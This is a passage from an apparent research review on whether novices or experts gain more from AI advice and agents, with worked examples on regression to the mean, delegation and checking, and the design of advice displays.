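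"Similar" can also mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. Suppose non-experts gained more in all 17 settings, but each study had a 40% chance of detecting it. About seven would report larger gains for non-experts and ten would report no clear difference, which isn't far from the actual count. The two studies that favoured experts would be harder to explain that way. The same count could arise if non-experts gained more in some settings but not others, and the count alone can't distinguish the two possibilities.

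The break-even calculation gives a good reason to expect results to differ between settings. With the same invented novice and expert, the novice would benefit more if the AI were right 80% of the time, but there would be no difference if it were right 50% of the time. A useful tally would need to record how accurate the AI was compared with each group.

Who counts as an expert also varies. Most of the studies defined expertise by years of practice or level of training, so a resident could be the expert in one study and the novice in another. Jackson and colleagues included only healthcare professionals with relevant knowledge, which leaves out lay people. They also required at least 30 participants per study and excluded 222 articles at the final stage for having fewer. The size requirement removes some of the least reliable results, but also many of the experiments with highly specialised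 doctors, who are hard to recruit.

The findings on behaviour are just as mixed. Of 11 studies of how clinicians used AI advice, four found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. In four of five studies, experts expressed less trust in the AI or found it less helpful. Expertise seems to be linked more consistently to a lower opinion of AI than to a difference in behaviour.

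### How luck can make the weakest seem to gain most

Yu and colleagues' study of radiologists showed that luck can make weak performers seem to gain most when researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases. Their figures also show how large this false effect can be. Yu and colleagues measured error on a scale from 0 to 100, as the distance from the average judgment of chest specialists.

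When unaided error and improvement were measured on the same cases, each additional point of unaided error went with an extra 0.357 points of improvement, a highly significant link. The link was no longer significant when they were measured on separate cases, a method called split sampling.

The cause is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an unusually good or bad score to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose many radiologists are equally skilled, and each would get 80% right over a very large number of cases. Each reads 25 cases alone, and luck spreads their scores by about 8 points either way. AI then raises everyone's true accuracy by 5 points. Those who happened to score 72% alone will average 85% with AI and seem to have gained 13 points. Those who scored 88% alone will also average 85%, so AI will seem to have lowered their accuracy by 3 points.

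The algebra shows why collecting different cases for the AI condition doesn't by itself solve the problem. Let u be a radiologist's true unaided error, v the true error with AI, and e the luck in the unaided measurement. The measured unaided error is u + e, and the measured improvement is u + e − v, plus some unrelated luck in the AI condition. The same e appears in both, so

**measured covariance = true covariance + variance of e**

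When researchers use the same cases to measure skill and improvement, luck always makes weak performers look as though they gained more, because bad luck on those cases lowers measured skill and raises measured improvement. If skill and improvement were unrelated, the size of this false link would equal the share of the variation in measured skill that comes from luck. To remove it, researchers have to measure skill on different cases from those they use to measure improvement.

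Splitting the cases leaves fewer for measuring skill, which makes the measure noisier and can hide a true link. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how much of the variation was noise and scaling up the result. The corrected link was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For three of the 15 possible X-ray findings, it looked significant at first, but not after they adjusted for the number of tests.

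Professional background was no better at predicting who would gain more, even when Yu and colleagues combined years of experience, chest specialism and familiarity with AI tools in one model. The group predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the group predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

The average change in individual radiologists' error ranged from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 1.3, although some of that spread is luck. The AI's accuracy on a given case was a much better predictor of whether its advice helped than anything known about the radiologist. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the specialists' judgment, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was 40 to 60 points out, their error rose by 3.6 points, and when it was more than 80 points out, by 16.8. The AI was that far out in only 371 of more than 176,000 readings.

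The lack of a link between skill and gain doesn't contradict the face experiment by Caplin and colleagues, in which less able people gained more even on separate questions. If switch rates stay the same, the formula implies that each extra point of unaided accuracy reduces the gain by the person's average switch rate, a·s_R + (1 − a)·s_W. The reduction is 0.8 points for someone who follows the AI in 80% of disagreements and 0.2 points for someone who follows it in 20%. The link should therefore be weak and hard to detect among professionals who mostly keep their own view, and differences in calibration may hide it further. The radiologists who were more accurate without AI were still more accurate with it.

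### Can people in the middle gain most?

In the studies described so far, gains have either fallen with knowledge or shown no pattern. Some researchers have instead found that people with moderate experience gain more than beginners or veterans. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The workers resolved requests for technical help, such as restoring someone's access to a server. They normally did this by finding the right set of instructions among more than 7,000 and following it by hand. A new tool suggested the most likely sets and, once the worker chose one and checked its settings, carried it out automatically.

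Most workers received four problems to solve by hand and nearly identical versions to solve with the tool, in random order. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers this. Overall, the workers solved about as many problems with the tool as without it. But those with moderate experience did significantly better with it, those with ten years or more did about the same, and those with up to three years did worse.

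Allen and Choudhury explain the curve with two opposing effects of experience. As people gain experience, their ability to judge and use the tool's suggestions rises quickly and then levels off, while their aversion to following them starts low and keeps growing. People with moderate experience know enough to use good advice and haven't yet become reluctant to take it.

The formula can reproduce this. The table uses invented workers and an AI that is right 90% of the time.

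| Invented worker | Right alone | Switches when the AI is right | Switches when the AI is wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 50% | 30% | 30% | +12.0 points |
| Middle | 65% | 70% | 30% | +20.1 |
| Senior | 80% | 30% | 10% | +4.6 |

The junior can't tell good suggestions from bad and mostly ignores them, while the senior can but is reluctant to use even the good ones. The curve depends heavily on how often the junior follows the AI. A junior who followed it in 60% of disagreements, still without any idea of when it was right, would gain 24 points and overtake the middle worker. Aversion doesn't fully explain the senior's low gain. If the senior took right advice as readily as the middle worker, the gain would still be only 11.8 points, because the senior has fewer mistakes to correct.

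In the real experiment, the least and most experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions, usually by declining to use the tool on a problem. Judging by the records, their reasons probably differed. The least experienced tended to decline problems that took their colleagues nine minutes longer on average, perhaps because they couldn't understand them. The most experienced declined problems that were no harder than the ones they accepted. Of the problems they attempted with the tool, more experienced workers tended to solve more.

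Interviews supported this account. Junior workers said they hadn't known what to do with some problems. Senior workers believed they understood better than the tool how the company's systems fitted together. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," one said. A careless fix could bring down an important server, and they expected to be held responsible for any damage. They may have been too cautious with a tool that was right so often, but a count of problems solved doesn't include the damage a crash would do.

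The scoring probably explains part of why the least experienced workers did poorly. In most of the experiments described so far, people who reject advice keep their own answer, which may be right. Here, a problem counted as unsolved if the worker declined to use the tool, even if the worker could have solved it alone. In normal work, someone would have gone on to fix it by hand. This scoring helps explain how a tool that was right 90% of the time could make anyone's results worse, which the formula wouldn't otherwise predict for workers like these.

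The shape of the curve has reasonable support. It also appeared when Allen and Choudhury looked only at the first version of each problem, looked only at workers in the middle job grade, or used methods that didn't assume a curve in advance. But the company gave different problems to different grades, and the researchers couldn't assign experience at random. They acknowledge that the comparisons behind the explanation are exploratory. All the workers were between 23 and 35, so even the veterans were fairly young, and the experiment lasted four hours, so nobody had much time to learn how reliable the tool was. The experiment also can't show whether senior workers distrusted the tool's suggestions or its ability to carry them out.

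### Practice and seniority

People who stay in a job practise its tasks and also tend to take on wider responsibilities, so years of experience reflect at least two things. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2019) separated these in *Friend or Foe?*, a field study of medical chart coders, who turn patients' records into standard codes. They built an AI for a company's coders and compared workers by how many charts they had coded and how senior they were.

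Coders with more practice at the task gained more from AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lower trust in the AI rather than to seniority itself. They suggest that senior workers trust it less because they have broader responsibilities, which matches what the senior IT workers said about being answerable for a crash.

If both effects are real, they could also explain a curve that peaks in the middle, because each year might add mostly practice early in a career and mostly responsibility later. Practised coders gained more from the AI than beginners did, even though they presumably made fewer mistakes for it to correct. They must have benefited in some other way, perhaps by checking its suggestions faster. The study measured productivity, which can rise because people work faster, so it doesn't show that their answers became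 more accurate.

The evidence comes from one company and one kind of work, and the researchers could not randomly assign seniority to coders. Trust could be a result of how much the AI helped as well as a cause. Still, the distinction may help explain why years of experience predict so little in other studies. Among Yu and colleagues' radiologists, for example, a long career could have brought both more practice at reading X-rays and more reluctance to change a diagnosis, but the study recorded only the number of years.

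## Does the pattern hold when the AI drafts, converses or does the work?

In most experiments so far, the AI gave short advice, such as a diagnosis or a number. People now also ask AI for whole reports, legal drafts and data analyses, which they edit or pass on unchanged. They often have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so researchers can't count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Instead, researchers usually grade the finished work and compare it with what similar people produce without AI.

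Long pieces of work are also harder to check, because a mistake can be anywhere in text that reads well. Suppose an AI produces an analysis with 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only 36% of its analyses will be free of mistakes. A novice who finds and fixes a fifth of the mistakes raises that to 44%, and an expert who finds and fixes four-fifths raises it to 82%. On any single step, their accuracy would barely differ, at 96% for the novice and 99% for the expert.

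Checking an AI's work can take more knowledge than asking for it. Anyone can ask an AI to draft a contract, but a reader will only notice a missing clause if they know it should be there.

### Work that the AI could and couldn't do

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant did one task without AI, then a second task either without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

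For about half of the consultants, the second task was to develop a new shoe, which involved thinking up ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet for this case looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 answered incorrectly when given only the instructions and the material.

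| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

*Who the Agent Rewards* reports that, on the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those in the upper half.

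Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the same first scores to sort the consultants and to measure their improvement. Consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, on average, which suggests that the two halves might have moved closer together even without AI. That average includes consultants with and without AI, however, so AI may have caused part of the narrowing. The standard deviation of individual scores was also higher with AI (0.61 with GPT-4 alone and 0.52 with GPT-4 plus training) than without it (0.45). If AI mainly brought weaker consultants up to the level of stronger ones, we would expect the spread to shrink.

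Consultants with AI were less accurate on the brand case, but graders who didn't know the right answer rated their recommendations as more coherent, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The regressions imply that a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7 for coherence, while a right one written without it scored about 6.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether weaker consultants lost more when GPT-4 was wrong, because the main analysis estimates a single average loss for everyone. Consultants with less time at the firm were 12 points less likely to be right, but that figure covers all three groups, including the one without AI. The group trained in prompting did worse than the group given GPT-4 alone, although the difference was borderline, so knowing how to use the tool was no substitute for reading the interviews. Newer models might solve this case, but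 there are presumably other tasks on which they write well and get the answer wrong.

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students again gained most.

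The pattern was reversed in an experiment with small businesses in Kenya. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that Otis and colleagues found stronger entrepreneurs benefited from AI advice, while weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. One possible reason is that entrepreneurs have to choose which suggestions to act on and then carry them out, whereas consultants and law students in experiments are graded on the text they produce.

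### Better work without more knowledge

BCG consultants already knew something about launching products. But in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave others at the firm problems well outside their skills, of the kind BCG would normally have passed to a data scientist. Some of the 573 consultants had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The rest learned to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources. Each consultant worked on two of three 90-minute problems, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. ChatGPT could help with all three but couldn't solve any of them by itself.

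Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. As a group, they still did worse than BCG's data scientists. But those who already had some coding skill did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics, so even a little prior knowledge seems to have helped a lot. A large gap remained in prediction.

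The data scientists worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead they would have been with it. The scores also come only from the 487 people who submitted work. If struggling participants gave up more often in one group, that would distort the comparison.

When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Earlier experiments found that people using AI often overrate their own results, and these consultants seem to have overrated the tool. Someone who can produce an analysis with AI but can't tell where the AI is likely to fail is poorly equipped to check that analysis.

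One trial tested patent lawyers on work from their own profession. Under its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert associates would draft sections of patents and critique existing drafts, with and without AI, and two independent raters would score the work. In October 2026, David Autor and Tanya Rodchenko reported in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that AI raised the quality of work across the board. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgment than those who hadn't. Juniors who had used it showed no average gain in skill, but more of them had high scores and more had low ones.

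### Handing over a whole analysis

An AI agent can do more than a chatbot because it can write code, run it and assemble a finished piece of work with little supervision. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to think aloud while they used an agent. The group had five each of data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers. They had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

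The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to create a stand-in, as the instructions pointed out. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it defined the stand-in with the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, a model could count everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, and then "predict" departures from working hours. Such a model can look more than 90% accurate, but it is only reproducing the definition of the stand-in.

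Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and skill in data science.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a complete, working analysis with example results | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average score for validity | 50% | 59% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 22% | 51% |
| Built a circular model, among those who built one | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

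None of the eleven people with a circular model noticed the problem. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided it.

Experts more often left work unfinished so they could check it. Four of them explored the data, chose the method themselves and questioned what the agent produced, and on average they completed only 16% of the work. One of the two data scientists who spotted the trap understood everything in their analysis but had finished an eighth of it. Two designers completed everything but couldn't answer any of the questions about how their model worked. Not every expert was careful, though. One handed the job to three further agents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

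Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence that they finished more is fairly strong for such a small study. Participants who let the agent build the model completed 68% of the task on average, compared with 27% for those who steered it. The finding about validity is less certain, because the two groups' validity scores differed by only 10 points, at 52% and 62%. The scores also covered only the parts that people reached, so anyone who never built a model couldn't lose marks for building a circular one. Among those who did build a model, experts made it circular almost as often as novices.

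The 30-minute limit probably made checking look like a bigger drawback than it would be at work. The company had originally given job applicants several days for this task, and the careful experts might have finished with that much time. Participants who were more comfortable delegating were more confident in their results, although those results were no better.

People can fail to check an analysis even when no AI is involved. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review by themselves. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. One passage interpreted a correlation as negative when it was about zero (−0.005), and all 20 participants missed the error.

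Asking the agent to check its own work didn't solve the problem either. Two novices did this and finished the whole task, but neither discovered that their model was circular. Scientists also seem to rely on an agent's explanation of its work, which can easily repeat the mistake it is supposed to reveal. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists checked an analysis by reading the agent's written explanation 50 times, by looking at its code 31 times and by drawing on their own knowledge 14 times. The researchers didn't judge whether the analyses were correct, so the counts don't measure how well these checks worked.

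*Who the Agent Rewards* suggests that the studies conflict because chatbots help weaker workers catch up, while agents give an advantage to people who already know the subject. The AI company Anthropic found some support for this in usage records from its coding agent, Claude Code. Experts in a task's subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, whereas coding skill didn't seem to bring the same advantage. In *MUSE* (2026), an experiment with 15 users of data science agents, experience in programming or building agents likewise made no significant difference to task completion. These results fit the idea that knowledge of the subject matters more than knowledge of the tool, but people chose their own tasks in Claude Code, and experts may have chosen tasks they could describe well.

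### Choices without a wrong answer

Much expert work consists of choices with several reasonable answers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic that tested who makes these choices when an agent does the analysis. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive. They then advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end the programme.

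On the way, they faced four decisions about method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- adjust for differences in the level of productivity, or compare changes over time
- assess the programme for all member farms or only for those enrolled
- give more weight to farms that produce more, or count every farm equally

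For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four decisions about method, compared with 50% by chance, so an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

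Both options were defensible every time, so these figures measure influence, not error. Analysts who followed the agent weren't overrelying on it in the sense used so far, because there was no right answer to give up. Someone with no strong view on two reasonable methods loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. Most of the analysts may also have had no settled view when they saw the agent's argument, which would help explain why they followed it so much more than experts did in experiments that had them answer first.

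The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear. Its push towards one recommendation raised that option's share by 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices about method affected the estimate on which analysts based their advice. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four randomly assigned preferences about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's preferences could therefore influence a recommendation even if the analyst made the final decision independently.

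When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and all of them were specialists, so there were no novices for comparison. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

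The agent seems to have helped with the parts of the work that had right and wrong answers. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two sets of analysts were comparable, experts became much more accurate while leaving most judgment calls to the agent. That may be worthwhile for a single team, but if many teams use the same model, they could all make the same debatable choices and mistake the result for independent agreement.

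### A model of delegating and checking

Experts in these studies sometimes hand over work that they could have checked. Carelessness may explain this, but checking also takes effort, and the person who checks may get little of the benefit. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out what a fully rational worker would do.

Their worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI, and s, the effort to spend on checking what it produces. A worker is right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Checking finds a share φ(s) of the AI's errors. No effort finds none, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer than the last. When workers find an error, they redo the task by hand, with their usual chance of success. So

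**chance of a right result = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w**

The three terms are tasks that the worker does well by hand, tasks that the AI does well, and tasks that the AI gets wrong but the worker catches and fixes. Workers gain from correct results, lose from wrong ones, and put effort into doing, checking and redoing the work. Employers have more at stake in the result and do less of that work.

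The table applies the model to three workers who are equally good at doing the task and differ only in how well they check. It uses the values from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's illustration of their model, and sets the cost of doing the task by hand at 2.5. Workers are right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right result is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a wrong one costs the worker 6 and the employer 12.

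| | AI errors found | Right results | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, working by hand | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Poor checker, with AI | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Moderate checker, with AI | 23% | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Good checker, with AI | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

All three workers prefer to delegate because it saves them work. The good checker also becomes more accurate. The poor checker finds so few errors per hour that checking isn't worth the effort, and accepts a 10-point drop in accuracy in return for easier work. Nobody here is overconfident or biased in favour of machines. The employer, who bears most of the losses from mistakes, is worse off with two of the three workers than before they had AI.

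The model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. A worker's payoff is linear in d, so it is best to delegate either everything or nothing. If the cost of working by hand rose from just below 1.4 to just above it, the poor checker would switch from doing every task themselves to delegating every task, and their accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%. An employer could therefore see quality fall sharply after a small change in workload or in the convenience of the tool.

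For novices, the prediction depends on how accurate they are without AI. Someone who is right only half the time would improve to 65% by delegating everything to this AI without checking. In the model, people lose accuracy by delegating if they do the task better than the AI but are bad at finding its mistakes. If the AI were right 90% of the time, even the poor checker would become more accurate by delegating, so such losses should become rarer as AI improves.

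Some of the model's assumptions are too favourable to the human checker. It assumes that checking never turns a right result into a wrong one, but the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study rejected most of the AI's correct advice when they disagreed with it. It also assumes that workers have their usual chance of success when they redo a task that the AI got wrong. If the same tasks are difficult for people and AI, as they were for the mammogram readers and their software, that chance will be lower, and even good checkers will gain less than the table shows.

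## Which ways of giving advice suit novices, and which suit experts?

The people who build an AI adviser decide what it shows, when it stays silent and whether the user has the last word. Many of these choices make users more or less willing to follow the AI. For the invented novice and expert from earlier, making the novice more cautious and the expert less cautious would usually be a mistake, even though novices often give up right answers for wrong advice and experts often keep wrong answers when the advice is right.

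### What caution costs

Suppose again that the AI is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, there are 320 where the AI is right and the novice is wrong, and 120 where the novice is right and the AI is wrong. If a warning makes the novice half as likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, the novice keeps 42 right answers they would otherwise have changed but misses 128 corrections. The net gain from the AI falls from 17.2 percentage points to 8.6.

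To help this novice, a warning has to lower the switch rate for wrong advice by at least 2.7 times as many percentage points as the rate for right advice. The expert has only 120 errors that the AI could correct and 170 right answers that it could turn wrong, so a warning that lowered both rates by the same number of points would help. General caution is therefore better for the expert, who is already cautious. If the AI were right 95% of the time, general caution would harm both.

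A better design would help people reject more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers.

### Explanations

An explanation can help people use correct advice that they might otherwise reject or fail to understand. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians a correct diagnosis with every chest X-ray. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who then did about as well as radiologists. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

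The reported p-values suggest that the difference between 5.7% and 3.4% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that marks help non-specialists more. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists a good deal too. All the advice was right, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%, and the experiment can't show whether a mark in the wrong place would mislead people.

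*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of both right and wrong AI advice on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, some users saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, or a plain-language explanation from a large language model.

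The language model's explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they seem to have made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. Xu and colleagues report that experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong, but the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that in the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, these explanations harmed physicians. Because these accounts conflict, the effect on lay people is the safer finding. Some of the difference between the groups may also come from their tasks, since lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while physicians chose between several skin diseases.

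Explanations don't always involve this trade-off. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test and an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction scored 48.5%, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model scored 72.5%. The second group agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. Both figures were the highest of any condition.

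One likely reason is that these questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a careful reader can follow an explanation and find any step that is wrong. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border, however, may be unable to tell whether it is irregular enough to matter. Explanations may therefore suit novices who can check them, but mainly persuade those who can't.

### Pointing without answering

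An AI can also tell people that a decision matters and leave them to make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with ordinary advice in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025). They studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. They also played some games without help.

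Alerts and move recommendations were both better than no help. Alerts gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while less experienced players gained less from them. An alert is useful to people who can find the answer once they know to look for it. A strong player who might have made a routine move stops to look for a better one, but a beginner can look for just as long and not see it.

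When the AI told players which move to make, they decided quickly, but on later moves without help they took longer and made more mistakes. After alerts, they played these later moves better. Poulidis and colleagues think that being given the answer interrupts players' own thinking and leaves them less prepared for the moves that follow.

Advice may also fail because of the position it leads to. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong AI picks the best move by assuming equally strong play afterwards, so the move can lead to a position that the AI would win but the player can't handle. The paper proposes that an AI should recommend moves by how well the person is likely to do after them. By that standard, a novice and an expert in the same position might need different advice, even though only one move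 is objectively best.

The AI in the chess experiment was extremely accurate, so the results don't show how alerts affect people when the AI makes mistakes. An alert can't pass on a wrong answer, but it can fail to appear, which was also the risk with the mammogram software described earlier.

### Silence

In their personal finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues also tested whether self-rated experts would stay more receptive to advice if the AI sometimes gave none. The 455 participants each made eight decisions. One group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group received advice every time. The researchers measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions.

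| | Self-rated experts (115 people) | Everyone else (340 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice when the AI always gave it | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Accepted advice when the AI was sometimes silent | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden when the AI always advised (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Mental burden when the AI was sometimes silent (1–5) | 2.14 | 2.81 |

Silence affected self-rated experts significantly differently from everyone else. Taken alone, the fall among the others could be due to chance, but since all the advice was right, any real fall would mean they rejected good advice.

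The AI's occasional silence seems mainly to have kept experts from losing interest in its advice. Among experts who had first chosen a poor option, acceptance of the advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but went from 61% to 67% when it was sometimes silent. In an exploratory analysis, the final choices of experts in the sometimes-silent group were also more often right.

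As Wolczynski and colleagues expected, the experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but in the researchers' analysis this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The always-advised group may also have lost patience because, on the two decisions where the other group saw no advice, its AI recommended an alternative that was no better than a good choice the experts might already have made. The researchers found no sign that frequent disagreement put experts off, but a modest effect would be hard to detect with so few experts.

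The effect of silence differed with how expert people felt, but not with how accurate their first answers were. A system that stayed silent only for people with good scores might therefore miss those who respond best to silence.

The experiment also didn't test what is probably the main advantage of silence, avoiding wrong advice when the AI is unsure, because its silences were random. In practice, when an AI should stay silent depends on the user's knowledge. For instance, advice that is right 65% of the time would be worth giving to the invented novice but not to the expert.

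### Training people to judge their own certainty

Well-calibrated people seem to gain more from AI, so another approach is to change how confident users are in their own answers. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried three ways of doing this with people predicting incomes. One was to ask them to think about why the opposite answer might be right, another was to have them treat their answer as a bet, and the third was to give them feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

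In a test without AI, considering the opposite and receiving feedback both made people's confidence better calibrated, but considering the opposite took more mental effort and participants liked it less. In another experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's confidence reduced underreliance and improved their accuracy but didn't reduce overreliance.

This training addresses the error that experts are more prone to, which is ignoring good advice. Someone who learns that they are right less often than they thought has a reason to listen to the AI more, but no new way to recognise its mistakes. The same lesson could help overconfident novices, who miss even more corrections than experts do when they ignore good advice. Ma, Shi and colleagues didn't set out to compare novices with experts, so their results are better evidence about which error the training reduces than about who needs it.

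An AI can also affect people's confidence by example. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this on 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with the right answers, then made another 100 judgments, seeing the AI's after each one, and then took a test without it. The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human judgments. One group saw these cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its classification.

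Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). At the start, nearly half of participants' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, which was far too certain for people who were right about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time must usually give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so it couldn't show these novices how to be less certain, as the cautious probabilities did.

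They became less certain in general but did not become better than the other groups at telling easy cells from hard ones, so they were more like Dev than Carla in the earlier example. Accuracy rose by about 3 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

The test came minutes after the practice, so the improvement may not last. Participants received no AI advice during the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the better-calibrated group would use advice more wisely. It also included no trained experts, and a cautious display would presumably be poor training for experts who already doubt themselves too much. The paper argues against secretly misreporting an AI's certainty, and suggests keeping the accurate probability available alongside any version meant for teaching.

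### Asking a second person

The designs so far leave the user to choose between their own answer and the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *hybrid confirmation tree* that removes this choice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who sees neither answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as finding skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They combined answers that people had given without AI, then compared the accuracy of the results with that of people who had received AI advice, so nobody used the tree in practice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall.

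In five of the datasets, the same people worked both with and without advice, so the researchers could sort them by their accuracy without advice. The table shows how many more points the tree scored than ordinary AI advice.

| First person | Any second person | Weak second person | Average second person | Strong second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
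| Strong | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

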